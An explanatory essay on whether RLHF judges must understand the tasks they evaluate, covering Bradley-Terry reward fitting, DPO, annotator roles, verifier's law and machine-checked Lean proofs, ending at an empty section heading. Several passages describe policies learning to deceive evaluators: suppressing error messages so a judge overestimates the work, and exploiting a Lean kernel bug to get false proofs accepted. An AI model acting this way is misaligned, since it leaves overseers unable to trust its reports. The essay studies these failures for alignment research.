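# Reward models and the competence of their judges: does evaluator understanding matter?

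## How judgements become a reward model, and what competence can mean

A reward model is a neural network that gives numerical scores to the outputs of another AI system. Developers build one by showing a judge many pairs of outputs, each pair answering the same request, asking which output is better, and training the network to predict the judge's choices. They then use its scores to train a second network, the policy, to produce more of what the judge would prefer. The judge may be a person (a human judge) or a language model instructed to grade (a model judge). With human judges, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

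The method suits goals that are hard to write as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of one- or two-second video clips, taking three to five seconds on average to choose between them. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which the researchers saw no clear way to score with a formula. Five years later, OpenAI applied the same method to its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that human judges preferred the outputs of the resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

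Any viewer can tell whether a robot has landed a backflip, but language models now write programs and proofs that many of their judges could not have written, and some that few people can follow. Whether a reward model still works when its judge does not understand the task depends on what information training uses from the judge and on what "understand" means.

### From a comparison to a trained policy

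The process starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers usually tune it on examples of good answers, and then take four steps:

1. They give the model a prompt and sample two outputs, a and b.
2. A judge reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two outputs and a label for the choice make up a preference pair.
3. They fit a reward model, r, to the pairs, so that the outputs judges picked tend to get the higher scores.
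4. They train the policy to produce outputs that r scores highly.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as judges. To save time, they had contractors rank four to nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

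P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) is the score of output a, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert calls the rule a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". The rule assumes that the judge's chance of making a mistake approaches zero as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues considered this too generous to people, so they assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, however large the gap.

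To fit r, developers adjust the network until the judges' actual choices are as probable as it can make them. In practice they minimise the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen output leads by two points, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is about 2.13, and the next update raises its score relative to the other. The network is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. The target is the judge's choice, and neither the rule nor the loss contains a term for whether an output is correct.

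In the last step, the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to outputs on which the reward model is accurate. Judges never see most of what the reward model scores at this stage. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

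Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, drops the separate reward model. It rests on a known result about the last step: for any reward r and any penalty strength β, one can write down the policy that best trades score against drift. That policy takes the starting model's probability for each output y, multiplies it by e^(r(y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving the same equation for the reward gives

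r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of y under the policy and under the starting model. The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore put the log ratio in place of r in the loss above and train the policy on the preference pairs directly. Each update makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. DPO saves a network and a training stage. It uses the same labels, though, and depends just as much on whoever gave them.

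### Two programs and four kinds of competence

Suppose a user asks for a program that checks whether any two numbers in a list add up to a given total. Program A reads the list once and stores each number, so it can look up whether the number needed to reach the total has already appeared. Program B compares every pair of numbers. B is shorter, has clearer comments, and gives the right answer on every short list, but on a list of a million numbers it needs about 500 billion comparisons and exceeds the time limit.

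The user does have long lists, so the best available verdict, or gold label, is A. Suppose 70 out of 100 judges pick B instead. Taken alone, this pair is fitted best by a reward model that scores B above A by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The policy will then learn to write more programs like B.

Perhaps they could not have written either program. Task competence, the ability to do the job oneself, is what people usually mean by expertise, but it does not by itself determine how well someone judges the programs. Someone who would never have thought of A's look-up may still see that B has one loop inside another and that the work will multiply, while a good programmer may skim B and miss it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies going back to 1990 in which people often misjudged whether code was correct when they had not run it.

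The ability to spot the fault is narrower, and this vote depended on it. It takes a habit of asking what happens when the input grows, plus enough familiarity with the code to answer. Judges without it still have to choose. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge who does not know the syntax may fall back on style, which here favours B.

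The judges may instead have had the skill but lacked the means to check, such as a test with a million numbers, a computer to run it on, documentation, or ten spare minutes. Even a person who cannot read code would see B stall if they ran that test. Findeis and colleagues measured how much this matters for model judges, using 310 competition-level programming problems, each with a correct solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Judges that only read the code picked the correct program in 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance, possibly because language models favour text that resembles their own. With a tool that executed the programs, a judge built on GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 31% to 71%, and a judge built on GPT-4o with more elaborate instructions went from 38% to 72%. These models are now old. The tool could also devise its own tests and draw conclusions from them, so part of the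 gain came from the tool's skill and not just from the facts it supplied. The two judges' similar final scores are consistent with this.

Zhuo and colleagues saw smaller gains on requests from real users. They run a public site where visitors compare code from two models after watching it run, and they had model judges predict about 4,700 of the visitors' votes. Logs and screenshots from the running programs raised GPT-4o's agreement with the votes from 54.6% to 63.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 56.7% to 62.3%, but lowered that of one open model, InternVL3-78B, from 57.3% to 46.8%. Extra information helps judges that can use it, and can sometimes substitute for an ability they lack. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise to evaluate, but some contractors used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did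 not speak.

The better answer also depends on what the user wants. If the lists never exceed a hundred numbers, B is arguably better because it is easier to read and change, but programming skill does not help a judge know how long the lists are. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 73 experts on 2,944 pairs of Python snippets in which both snippets solve the problem. The snippets in each pair differ in commenting, modularity, readability or complexity, where complexity means how fast running time and memory grow with the input. A and B differ in complexity, which the researchers treat as a matter of preference. The 25 software engineers they surveyed beforehand said that the importance of all four depends on the company and the project, and a hired judge seldom knows either. Ouyang and colleagues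 concede that their contractors had not written the prompts, could misread what the user intended, and could not see where an output would end up.

### Three roles for a judge

Whether a judge can be wrong depends on what the developers want the judgement for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that the technical literature tends to conflate.

Judges in the role Coyne calls extension answer as the system's designers would if they had the time, so a designer who disagrees with a label can overrule it. In the evidence role, a judgement is evidence of something independent of the designers, either a fact (is this medication dose correct?) or the views of a community (do people find this word offensive?). Judges in the authority role settle the matter because of who they are, and a lone contractor lacks that standing. Coyne likens these judges to a "mini-legislature",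 a representative group whose decision binds the developers even when the developers think it mistaken.

Competence means something different in each. Whether B finishes on a million numbers is a fact, and a judge may report it wrongly because they lack the skill or have no test to run. Coyne therefore wants developers to select judges of such facts for expertise, and allows them to exclude people who have none. Judges who provide evidence about a community's views need no special qualification, as long as the pool of judges resembles the community. Under extension, a competent judge knows what the designers prefer. An excellent programmer could be an incompetent judge in this sense, by liking long comments when the designers like short ones. Coyne classes Ouyang and colleagues' project as extension, since they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and picked contractors partly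 for agreement with the researchers.

Authority leaves the least room for error, because there is no outside standard for the judge to miss. But even a judge with the right to choose must understand the options. A judge who votes for B without noticing that it stalls has not decided that clarity is worth the delay.

Judgements of tone contrast most clearly with judgements of fact. A person who says whether they prefer a chatbot to sound excited or neutral can hardly be mistaken. They can be mistaken about which tone the company wants, but training in programming or medicine would not prevent that mistake.

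The roles also change how one should interpret disagreement. If two judges disagree about whether a program works, one of them is wrong, but perhaps neither is wrong if they disagree about tone. The 27% of comparisons on which Ouyang and colleagues' contractors disagreed could therefore reflect error, differences of taste, or both, and one cannot tell which from the figure alone. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that preference data typically has no "true label" because judges may legitimately differ, but they also name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of bad labels.

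An ordinary preference label mixes all of this together. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the qualities that a reward model compresses into one number. In the example, a judge who overlooked B's fault and a judge who saw it and did not mind produce the same label, so their judgements have the same effect on the loss. Coyne recommends that developers split the comparison into separate questions, each with its own judges and instructions. This takes more computation, and somebody still has to decide how much weight each answer gets. Without such a split, a judge's ignorance does damage through the factual part of the comparison, which is most of it for a program and very little for a greeting.

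### The three views

Researchers disagree about how much a judge has to bring to that factual part.

One view is that judges must understand the task, because a reward model can learn only from the differences that its judges notice.

Another view is that judges only need to recognise the better output, and that people can do this for work they could never produce. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks where people can "only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". Lambert says in a lecture, "It is far easier to judge than to generate".

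The remaining view is that the pretrained model already has the understanding, so the judges' labels only need to show which of its abilities people want it to use.

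## The case that judges must understand the task

The main argument for this view concerns where a reward model gets its information. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. A judge's label depends only on what the judge perceives and believes about the two outputs.
2. The reward model that best fits the labels reproduces the log-odds of the judges' choices, meaning the logarithm of the share who chose one output divided by the share who chose the other.
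3. If two outputs differ only in a way that judges cannot detect, the judges have no reason to favour either, so both get the same score.
4. If an output has an undetectable fault and also looks better than its rival, it gets the higher score.
5. Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. It therefore does nothing to remove faults that judges cannot detect, and it spreads any that come with a better appearance.

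None of these steps requires task competence. To "understand the task", in this argument, is only to notice the differences that matter.

### Working the numbers

Step 2 follows from the loss that developers minimise. Let d be the score of B minus the score of A, and let p be the share of judges who choose B. The average loss on this pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The slope of this expression with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when the reward model's predicted probability equals the observed share, which happens at

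d = log(p/(1 − p))

If A and B are equally tidy and no judge notices that B stalls on long lists, the judges split 50/50 and d is 0. Because the best policy weights each output by e^(r/β), equal scores leave the odds between the two programs unchanged. If the starting model wrote B four times out of ten, the trained policy does too.

Suppose again that B is the tidier program and 70% of judges choose it, which gives a reward gap of about 0.85 in its favour. Training the policy can magnify this preference. If the starting model was equally likely to write either program, a policy trained with a penalty strength of β = 1 writes B 70% of the time. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds in favour of B are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1.

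More labels only make the estimate more precise. With 100 judges, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.42 to 1.27, and with 10,000 judges it runs from about 0.80 to 0.89. More judges help when they err at random and most of them are right, but here most of them miss the same thing.

The calculation treats the pair in isolation, but in practice developers fit one reward model to thousands of pairs. If judges marked down other programs for nested loops, the model might give B a lower score too. The argument is therefore strongest for kinds of fault that judges miss in every comparison.

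### What can be learned from mistaken judges

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a general version of the argument for judges who see only part of what an AI system did. If a judge sees everything and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, the choice probabilities determine the difference in value between any two outputs, which is enough to identify the best policy. A judge who sees less has to form a belief about the rest and choose by expected value. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard training then learns only how good each output looks to the judge. The same holds for DPO.

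In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the judge sees only the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log does not mention the second installation, the judge cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A judge who considers hiding unlikely enough will teach the assistant to hide errors. The paper calls this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy gains reward by making the judge overestimate its performance.

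Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default, and a suspicious judge takes this to mean the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to print long logs that the judge would rather not read, which the researchers call overjustification. They prove that when the policy that looks best to the judge is not the best one, it must show at least one of these two failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

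A judge can also see everything and still misunderstand it, as when they are shown a complete proof that they cannot check. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) extend the theory to this case and ask whether developers could still learn what the judge wants. They recall an experiment that Dario Amodei and colleagues described in 2017, in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Judges watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval still reflected what they wanted, even though they were wrong about what the hand had done. If developers know that a judge believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as approval of grasping.

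To make this precise, Lang and Forré describe each output x by a list of features. Let λ(x) be the amounts of each feature that x really has, ε(x) the amounts that the judge believes it has, and w the value that the judge places on one unit of each. Then

true value of x = λ(x) · w

judge's score for x = ε(x) · w

where the dot means multiplying each amount by its value and adding up the results. The same w appears in both lines, so developers who work it out from the judge's scores can use it to compute true values.

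The assumptions are demanding. Value must be a weighted sum of features, and developers must know what the features are, how much of each feature every output actually has, and what the judge believes about each scored output. Only the weights, w, are unknown. In the main version, the judge also reports a numerical score. An appendix derives a similar result for choices between pairs of outputs, under the extra condition that the feature amounts add up to the same total for every output.

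One of their examples concerns code with four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The table lists what the judge believes about five programs. The scores are based on illustrative values of −5, −2, 1 and 3 that the judge places on these features, in that order.

| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
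| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Program 4 contains a vulnerability that the judge missed. Suppose developers have only the first four programs. They can infer from program 4 that validity is worth 3, and from the others that simplicity is worth 1 and a syntax error −2. But because the judge believes that none of the four has a vulnerability, any value for vulnerabilities fits the scores, including a large positive one that would reward a policy for adding them. The judge does spot the vulnerability in program 5 and scores that program −2. Subtracting 3 for validity shows that a vulnerability is worth −5. Developers can then correct program 4's score from 3 to −2.

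In general, developers can recover the true objective if they can build every possible output's real feature list by scaling and adding the feature lists that the judge believed outputs had. If they cannot, and know nothing else about the judge's values, several objectives fit the feedback equally well but disagree about some outputs. Developers cannot choose between these objectives by collecting more feedback on the same outputs, but they sometimes can with outside knowledge, such as knowing that the judge's values for two features are exact opposites.

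Lang and Forré conclude that, in practice, judges must sometimes believe they have found each kind of fault that can occur. This is a much weaker requirement than understanding every output. Mathematically, the judges don't even need to be right, because a false alarm about a vulnerability shows how much they mind vulnerabilities just as well as a real discovery does.

Correcting for the judge's mistakes still requires competence that the judge lacks. To correct program 4's score, developers must know that it has a vulnerability and that the judge overlooked it. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internals of a very capable language model. To imitate the judge's beliefs, they would prompt that model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They present this as a preliminary proposal and report no experiments. Lang and colleagues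 tested a simpler correction on their software-installation examples, using a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four settings. Training that accounted for the judge's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

Standard reward-model training makes no such correction. In Lang and Forré's terms, it treats the judge as having understood everything the network can understand, so it recovers the judge's scoring, including the mistakes, as the objective. A reward model that fitted the table exactly would still give program 4 a score of 3.

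### Contact with the problem

Another argument for the view, which needs no theory of the judge's beliefs, is that even an intelligent learner cannot master a problem without some contact with it. If a program were trained to play Go using ratings from people who did not know the rules and had no board to try the moves on, it would learn which moves look strong to people who cannot play. Actual Go programs learned from games that were won or lost under the rules, regardless of what anyone thought of the moves.

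Letting a program rate its own moves, however intelligent it is, only replaces these people's opinions with its own if it has never played a game or learned the rules either.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a similar case against relying on human feedback in general. They call ratings given before anyone has seen the consequences "human prejudgement", and argue that these usually put "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". A strategy that is better than it looks gets a low score, so the policy learns to avoid it. This is the same problem as in step 4 of the first argument, except that the judge misses a strength instead of a fault.

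They prefer grounded rewards, signals from the environment such as a student's exam results for an AI language tutor. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs, and became the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

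This is good evidence that contact with a problem can let a system surpass its judges. It is weaker evidence that judges need to understand the task, because contact with the problem can often replace understanding. Silver and Sutton count a person's report that a cake was tasty as a grounded reward, and expect it to produce better recipes than an expert's opinion of the recipe would. The person eating the cake does not need to know how to bake. Similarly, a judge who cannot read code can evaluate program B by running it on a long list.

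A judge's understanding matters more when consequences are slow, damaging or hard to see. A vulnerability may do no visible harm until somebody exploits it, and a ten-year research plan has to be scored before its results are known. Grounded signals also have to be the right ones. Silver and Sutton propose that users' feedback should adjust how a system combines measurements such as heart rate and hours of sleep into a reward, so users must notice when the combination no longer matches what they want.

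### From the labels to the trained model

The argument from undetectable differences shows that labels carry no information about a fault that judges never detect, but the trained reward model may still have that information. It usually starts as a pretrained language model, which may have learned from its training text that nested loops are slow on long lists.

It is also quite ordinary to know about something that one's judges cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope only one degree from where they had predicted.

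The formal results do not rule this out. Lang and colleagues say that no learning algorithm can pick the true objective out of those that fit the feedback "without further assumptions or inductive biases". An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several, and pretraining gives a network many such biases.

Friedl and colleagues consider an AI system trained to answer questions, including some about things its developers cannot observe. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about the system's behaviour is certain to make it report what it believes, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would accept. Training could still produce an honest system, but the theorem does not give the probability that it will. The theorem is also a reason not to rely too much on competent judges,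 since honesty is not guaranteed even when they make no mistakes during training.

The effect of the judges' ignorance therefore depends largely on whether it biases the labels. If judges only compare programs on short lists, the labels fit "fast enough" and "fast enough as far as a judge can tell" equally well, and the reward model's pretraining may determine which criterion it adopts. But when 70% of judges choose B, the labels favour the wrong answer. A reward model that put A ahead by 0.85 would have an average loss of 0.95 on that pair, against 0.61 for one that put B ahead by the same amount. Training would push the model towards B, whatever it had learned about loops in pretraining.

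## The case that recognising a better answer is enough

On this view, the judge only has to supply the goal, and the policy can learn how to reach it through training. Christiano and colleagues, for example, taught a simulated one-legged robot to backflip with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again, although nobody told it how to move a joint. For each pair of clips, the judge could pick either one, call them equal, or decline to compare them. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, so the judges contributed at most 225 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. The policy learned the rest by trial and error in the simulator.

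However, the researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves, and they could also have programmed it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the team spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the backflip. It worked, but the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant". The comparisons therefore saved time and captured something the formula missed, but the judges had another way to specify the skill.

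The paper's other experiments are better evidence about ordinary judges. For most of the standard robot tasks, contractors who knew nothing about the simulated environments compared clips after reading a one- or two-sentence description. About 700 comparisons were enough to train policies nearly as good as those trained on the tasks' true scores. Depending on the task, human comparisons were 50% to 100% as efficient as comparisons computed from the true score. They sometimes did better, as in the driving game Enduro, where contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car. This made the game easier to learn than its points did.

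Two details limit this result. The usual scoring for the robot tasks penalises large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Viewers cannot see torques, so the researchers removed the penalty before the experiment. The contractors therefore succeeded at goals they could see. In the game Qbert, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

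Judges do not have to foresee every failure, because they can object when one appears. In tests where a computer answered the comparisons, the researchers tried collecting them all at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never scored any, so the same volley repeated indefinitely. They concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

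### When checking is easier than doing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei makes the general claim that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do, and some are harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

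Computer science has an exact version of this asymmetry. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. In the NP problem 3-SAT, the task is to assign true or false to each of n variables so that a logical formula is true. Checking one assignment takes a single pass through the formula, but trying every assignment means checking 2^n of them, about a quadrillion for n = 50. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they were equal, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

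Wei draws a conclusion about training, which he calls verifier's law: the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can be checked at once
- the result of the check closely tracks real quality
- solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed

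A reward model can rank answers to any task quickly and at scale. It cannot make people agree, and its scores track quality only as far as the judges' labels and its own generalisation allow. When judges do not understand the task, the dispute is about whether people agree and how well the scores track quality.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would have trouble becoming popular. The record therefore supports the claim that AI learns checkable tasks, but it includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

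He adds that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone can mark a competition maths problem with an answer key, or check a program with a good set of tests. The judge needs less understanding because someone who understood the problem has already written the key or chosen the tests.

How easily something can be verified depends on what counts as checking, as one of Wei's examples shows. He writes that a team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but that any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify that photos load but cannot tell from the screen whether the site stores passwords safely.

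### A program that halts

The main objection is that this reasoning generalises from NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, but nothing follows about tasks in general.

The halting problem is a counterexample, because judging an answer is harder than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But a judge would have to decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. If one could, someone could write a program that applied the procedure to the program's own code, then ran forever if the verdict was "stops" and stopped if it was "runs forever", so either verdict would be wrong.

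Judging is harder than doing here because the task has many right answers. If a question has only one right answer, a judge who can work it out can check anyone else's answer by comparing the two, so checking is never much harder than doing. But writing a program that stops doesn't help a judge tell whether a different program stops. Most requests to language models, such as for an essay or a piece of software, also have many acceptable answers.

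Defenders of recognition reply that a judge only needs to decide whether the program in front of them stops, and does not need a method that works for every program. A program with no loops and no calls to itself, for example, plainly stops. If the judge cannot tell, they can send the program back. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high, and gets one too close to six inches for them to measure the difference, can ask for a higher pile.

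A judge who accepts only work they can confirm will reject some good work. If they can confirm only one in 20 good programs, the developers need about 20 times as many attempts, and therefore more computing time. Accepting bad work is more serious, because further attempts do not correct it.

The judge can also demand evidence along with the answer. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard, so a judge who sees only the product may be unable to tell that it has exactly two prime factors. If the author supplies the factors, the judge can multiply them and confirm that both are prime. In a small case such as 2,021, the factors are 43 and 47.

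Ordinary preference training does not automatically let judges reject what they cannot check. Christiano and colleagues let judges decline to compare two clips, but then left those pairs out of the data, so the reward model learned nothing from them. For a rejection to influence the policy, judges have to penalise outputs they cannot follow. If 95 out of 100 judges choose a program that clearly halts over one they cannot follow, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points, and the policy learns to write programs that judges can follow. But sound work also gets a low score when it is hard to follow, which is the limit that Silver and Sutton warn about.

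Rejecting unclear work does not help when a faulty program looks clear. A secure program has to withstand every possible input, so the judge has to search all of it for a weakness that its author needs to hide in only one place. Defenders answer that finding a weakness may be hard, but confirming one that a critic points out is usually easy. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write innocent-looking code that did something malicious, and the winning tricks tend to be easy to follow once explained. If a judge still doubts the explanation, the critic can carry out the attack.

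Confirming one weakness after another does not show that none remain. There may be weaknesses that most people could not recognise even with an explanation, and people would rarely notice examples of them. Defenders reply that difficulty should vary gradually, so if such weaknesses are common, there should also be some that take an hour to explain and others that take ten or a hundred.

This is a reasonable test, but the judge in it has help from a critic. The critic has to find the fault instead of the judge, and has to be about as good at finding faults as the author is at hiding them.

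### Short and long evaluations

One view is that fooling the judge is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that this reverses fairly quickly as the evaluation gets longer and includes critics who know as much as the author. How quickly depends on the kind of work. A few seconds are enough to compare two clips of a robot, where almost everything that matters is visible, but not to judge a research plan.

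Sceptics respond with a counting argument. Suppose an AI system has to write a plan for making future AI systems safe, and 2^100 of the possible documents contain a plan that would work. The number that look convincing depends on how long the judge spends on them. For illustration, it might be 2^300 for a quick judgement during training, 2^250 for an expert with a day, 2^200 with a month and 2^150 with five years. Longer evaluation rules out most of the convincing plans that would fail, but even after five years only about one convincing plan in a quadrillion would work.

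Convincing but wrong plans also outnumber good ones among the plans people could write, yet people sometimes write good ones because they don't choose at random from everything that sounds convincing. A trained policy doesn't choose at random either, and training doesn't change the relative odds of two equally convincing plans. The number of convincing but wrong plans therefore matters only insofar as it affects how likely the starting model was to write one.

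Suppose that 1% of the starting model's plans work, 1% are convincing but fail, and the other 98% are obviously bad. A judge with little understanding, who can recognise only the obviously bad plans, can raise the share of working plans from 1% to nearly 50%. But more feedback from the same judge cannot raise the share any further. If the convincing plans that fail are slightly more convincing than the plans that work, strong training pushes the share back down. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training leads models to be convincing rather than right.

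Critics of the view also doubt that more time and discussion reliably expose bad arguments. People are easily convinced by informal reasoning with hidden flaws. There are many examples in the history of philosophy, and others in cryptography. Before anyone could recognise a good cipher, cryptographers had to discover the kinds of attack it must withstand, which arguably took more work than designing any particular cipher. Nobody has proved that the widely used Advanced Encryption Standard is secure.

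The usual answer is that each of those discoveries was still easier to recognise than to make. For example, an attack that recovers the secret key convinces people who could never have invented it. This answer is good where a successful attack is unmistakable, but weaker for a philosophical argument or a safety plan, where an objection may be as hard to assess as the argument or plan itself.

A defender could claim that unaided people reliably avoid accepting bad work. If that were true, ordinary reward modelling would be enough. A more modest claim is that people with AI critics can judge work better than people with AI assistants can produce it. This could hold even if judges miss a great deal on their own, and how much they miss can be measured.

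### Proofs that a machine checks

In mathematics, a judge can assess a solution with almost no understanding of it. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which takes no ingenuity even if finding the proof took a great deal.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, together with a Lean version. The hypothesis was itself about the distance between checking and doing. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, even though checking a solution is quick. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

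2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, which refutes the hypothesis. The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound.

The Lean check confirmed the proof without requiring a person to follow each step. Fortnow had not verified it himself when he wrote that it was "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". He also had other reasons for confidence, since Anthropic had released its own proof and two researchers had posted simpler ones.

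Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short example. A natural way to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is to say that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. A person who knows both Lean and the theorem would notice the error without knowing how to prove the theorem.

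Real cases can be much harder to read. According to Xena, a Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Sometimes the formal theorem is different from the paper's. OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 of its mathematical results that autumn, and in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

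One solution is to divide the work between people and AI. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tests AI systems on 341 theorems that mathematicians with experience of Lean stated formally and audited. The proofs are left to the AI, so the mathematicians have to understand the problems but not the solutions.

The slow program B shows what can go wrong if the statement to be proved leaves something out. Someone could prove in Lean that B always reaches the right answer eventually, and the proof would be sound, but B would still be too slow for the user's long lists. The statement would have to include a limit on running time. Claims about running time can be awkward to formalise. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step about running time that was so obvious he had left it out of his written proof, but very complicated to prove in Lean.

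A Lean check also does not establish that the accompanying explanation is right. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up has an English version and a Lean version, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two do not correspond. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No method can therefore resolve them in every text, but an author can still rewrite an unclear passage.

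The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a kernel bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to their account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. A separate checker, nanoda, did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. A policy rewarded for accepted proofs during training is also rewarded for exploiting such a bug.

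Someone can check every step of a proof correctly and still lack much of what mathematicians mean by understanding. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked the whole proof. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow writes that he had none.

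## The case that the pretrained model already holds the understanding

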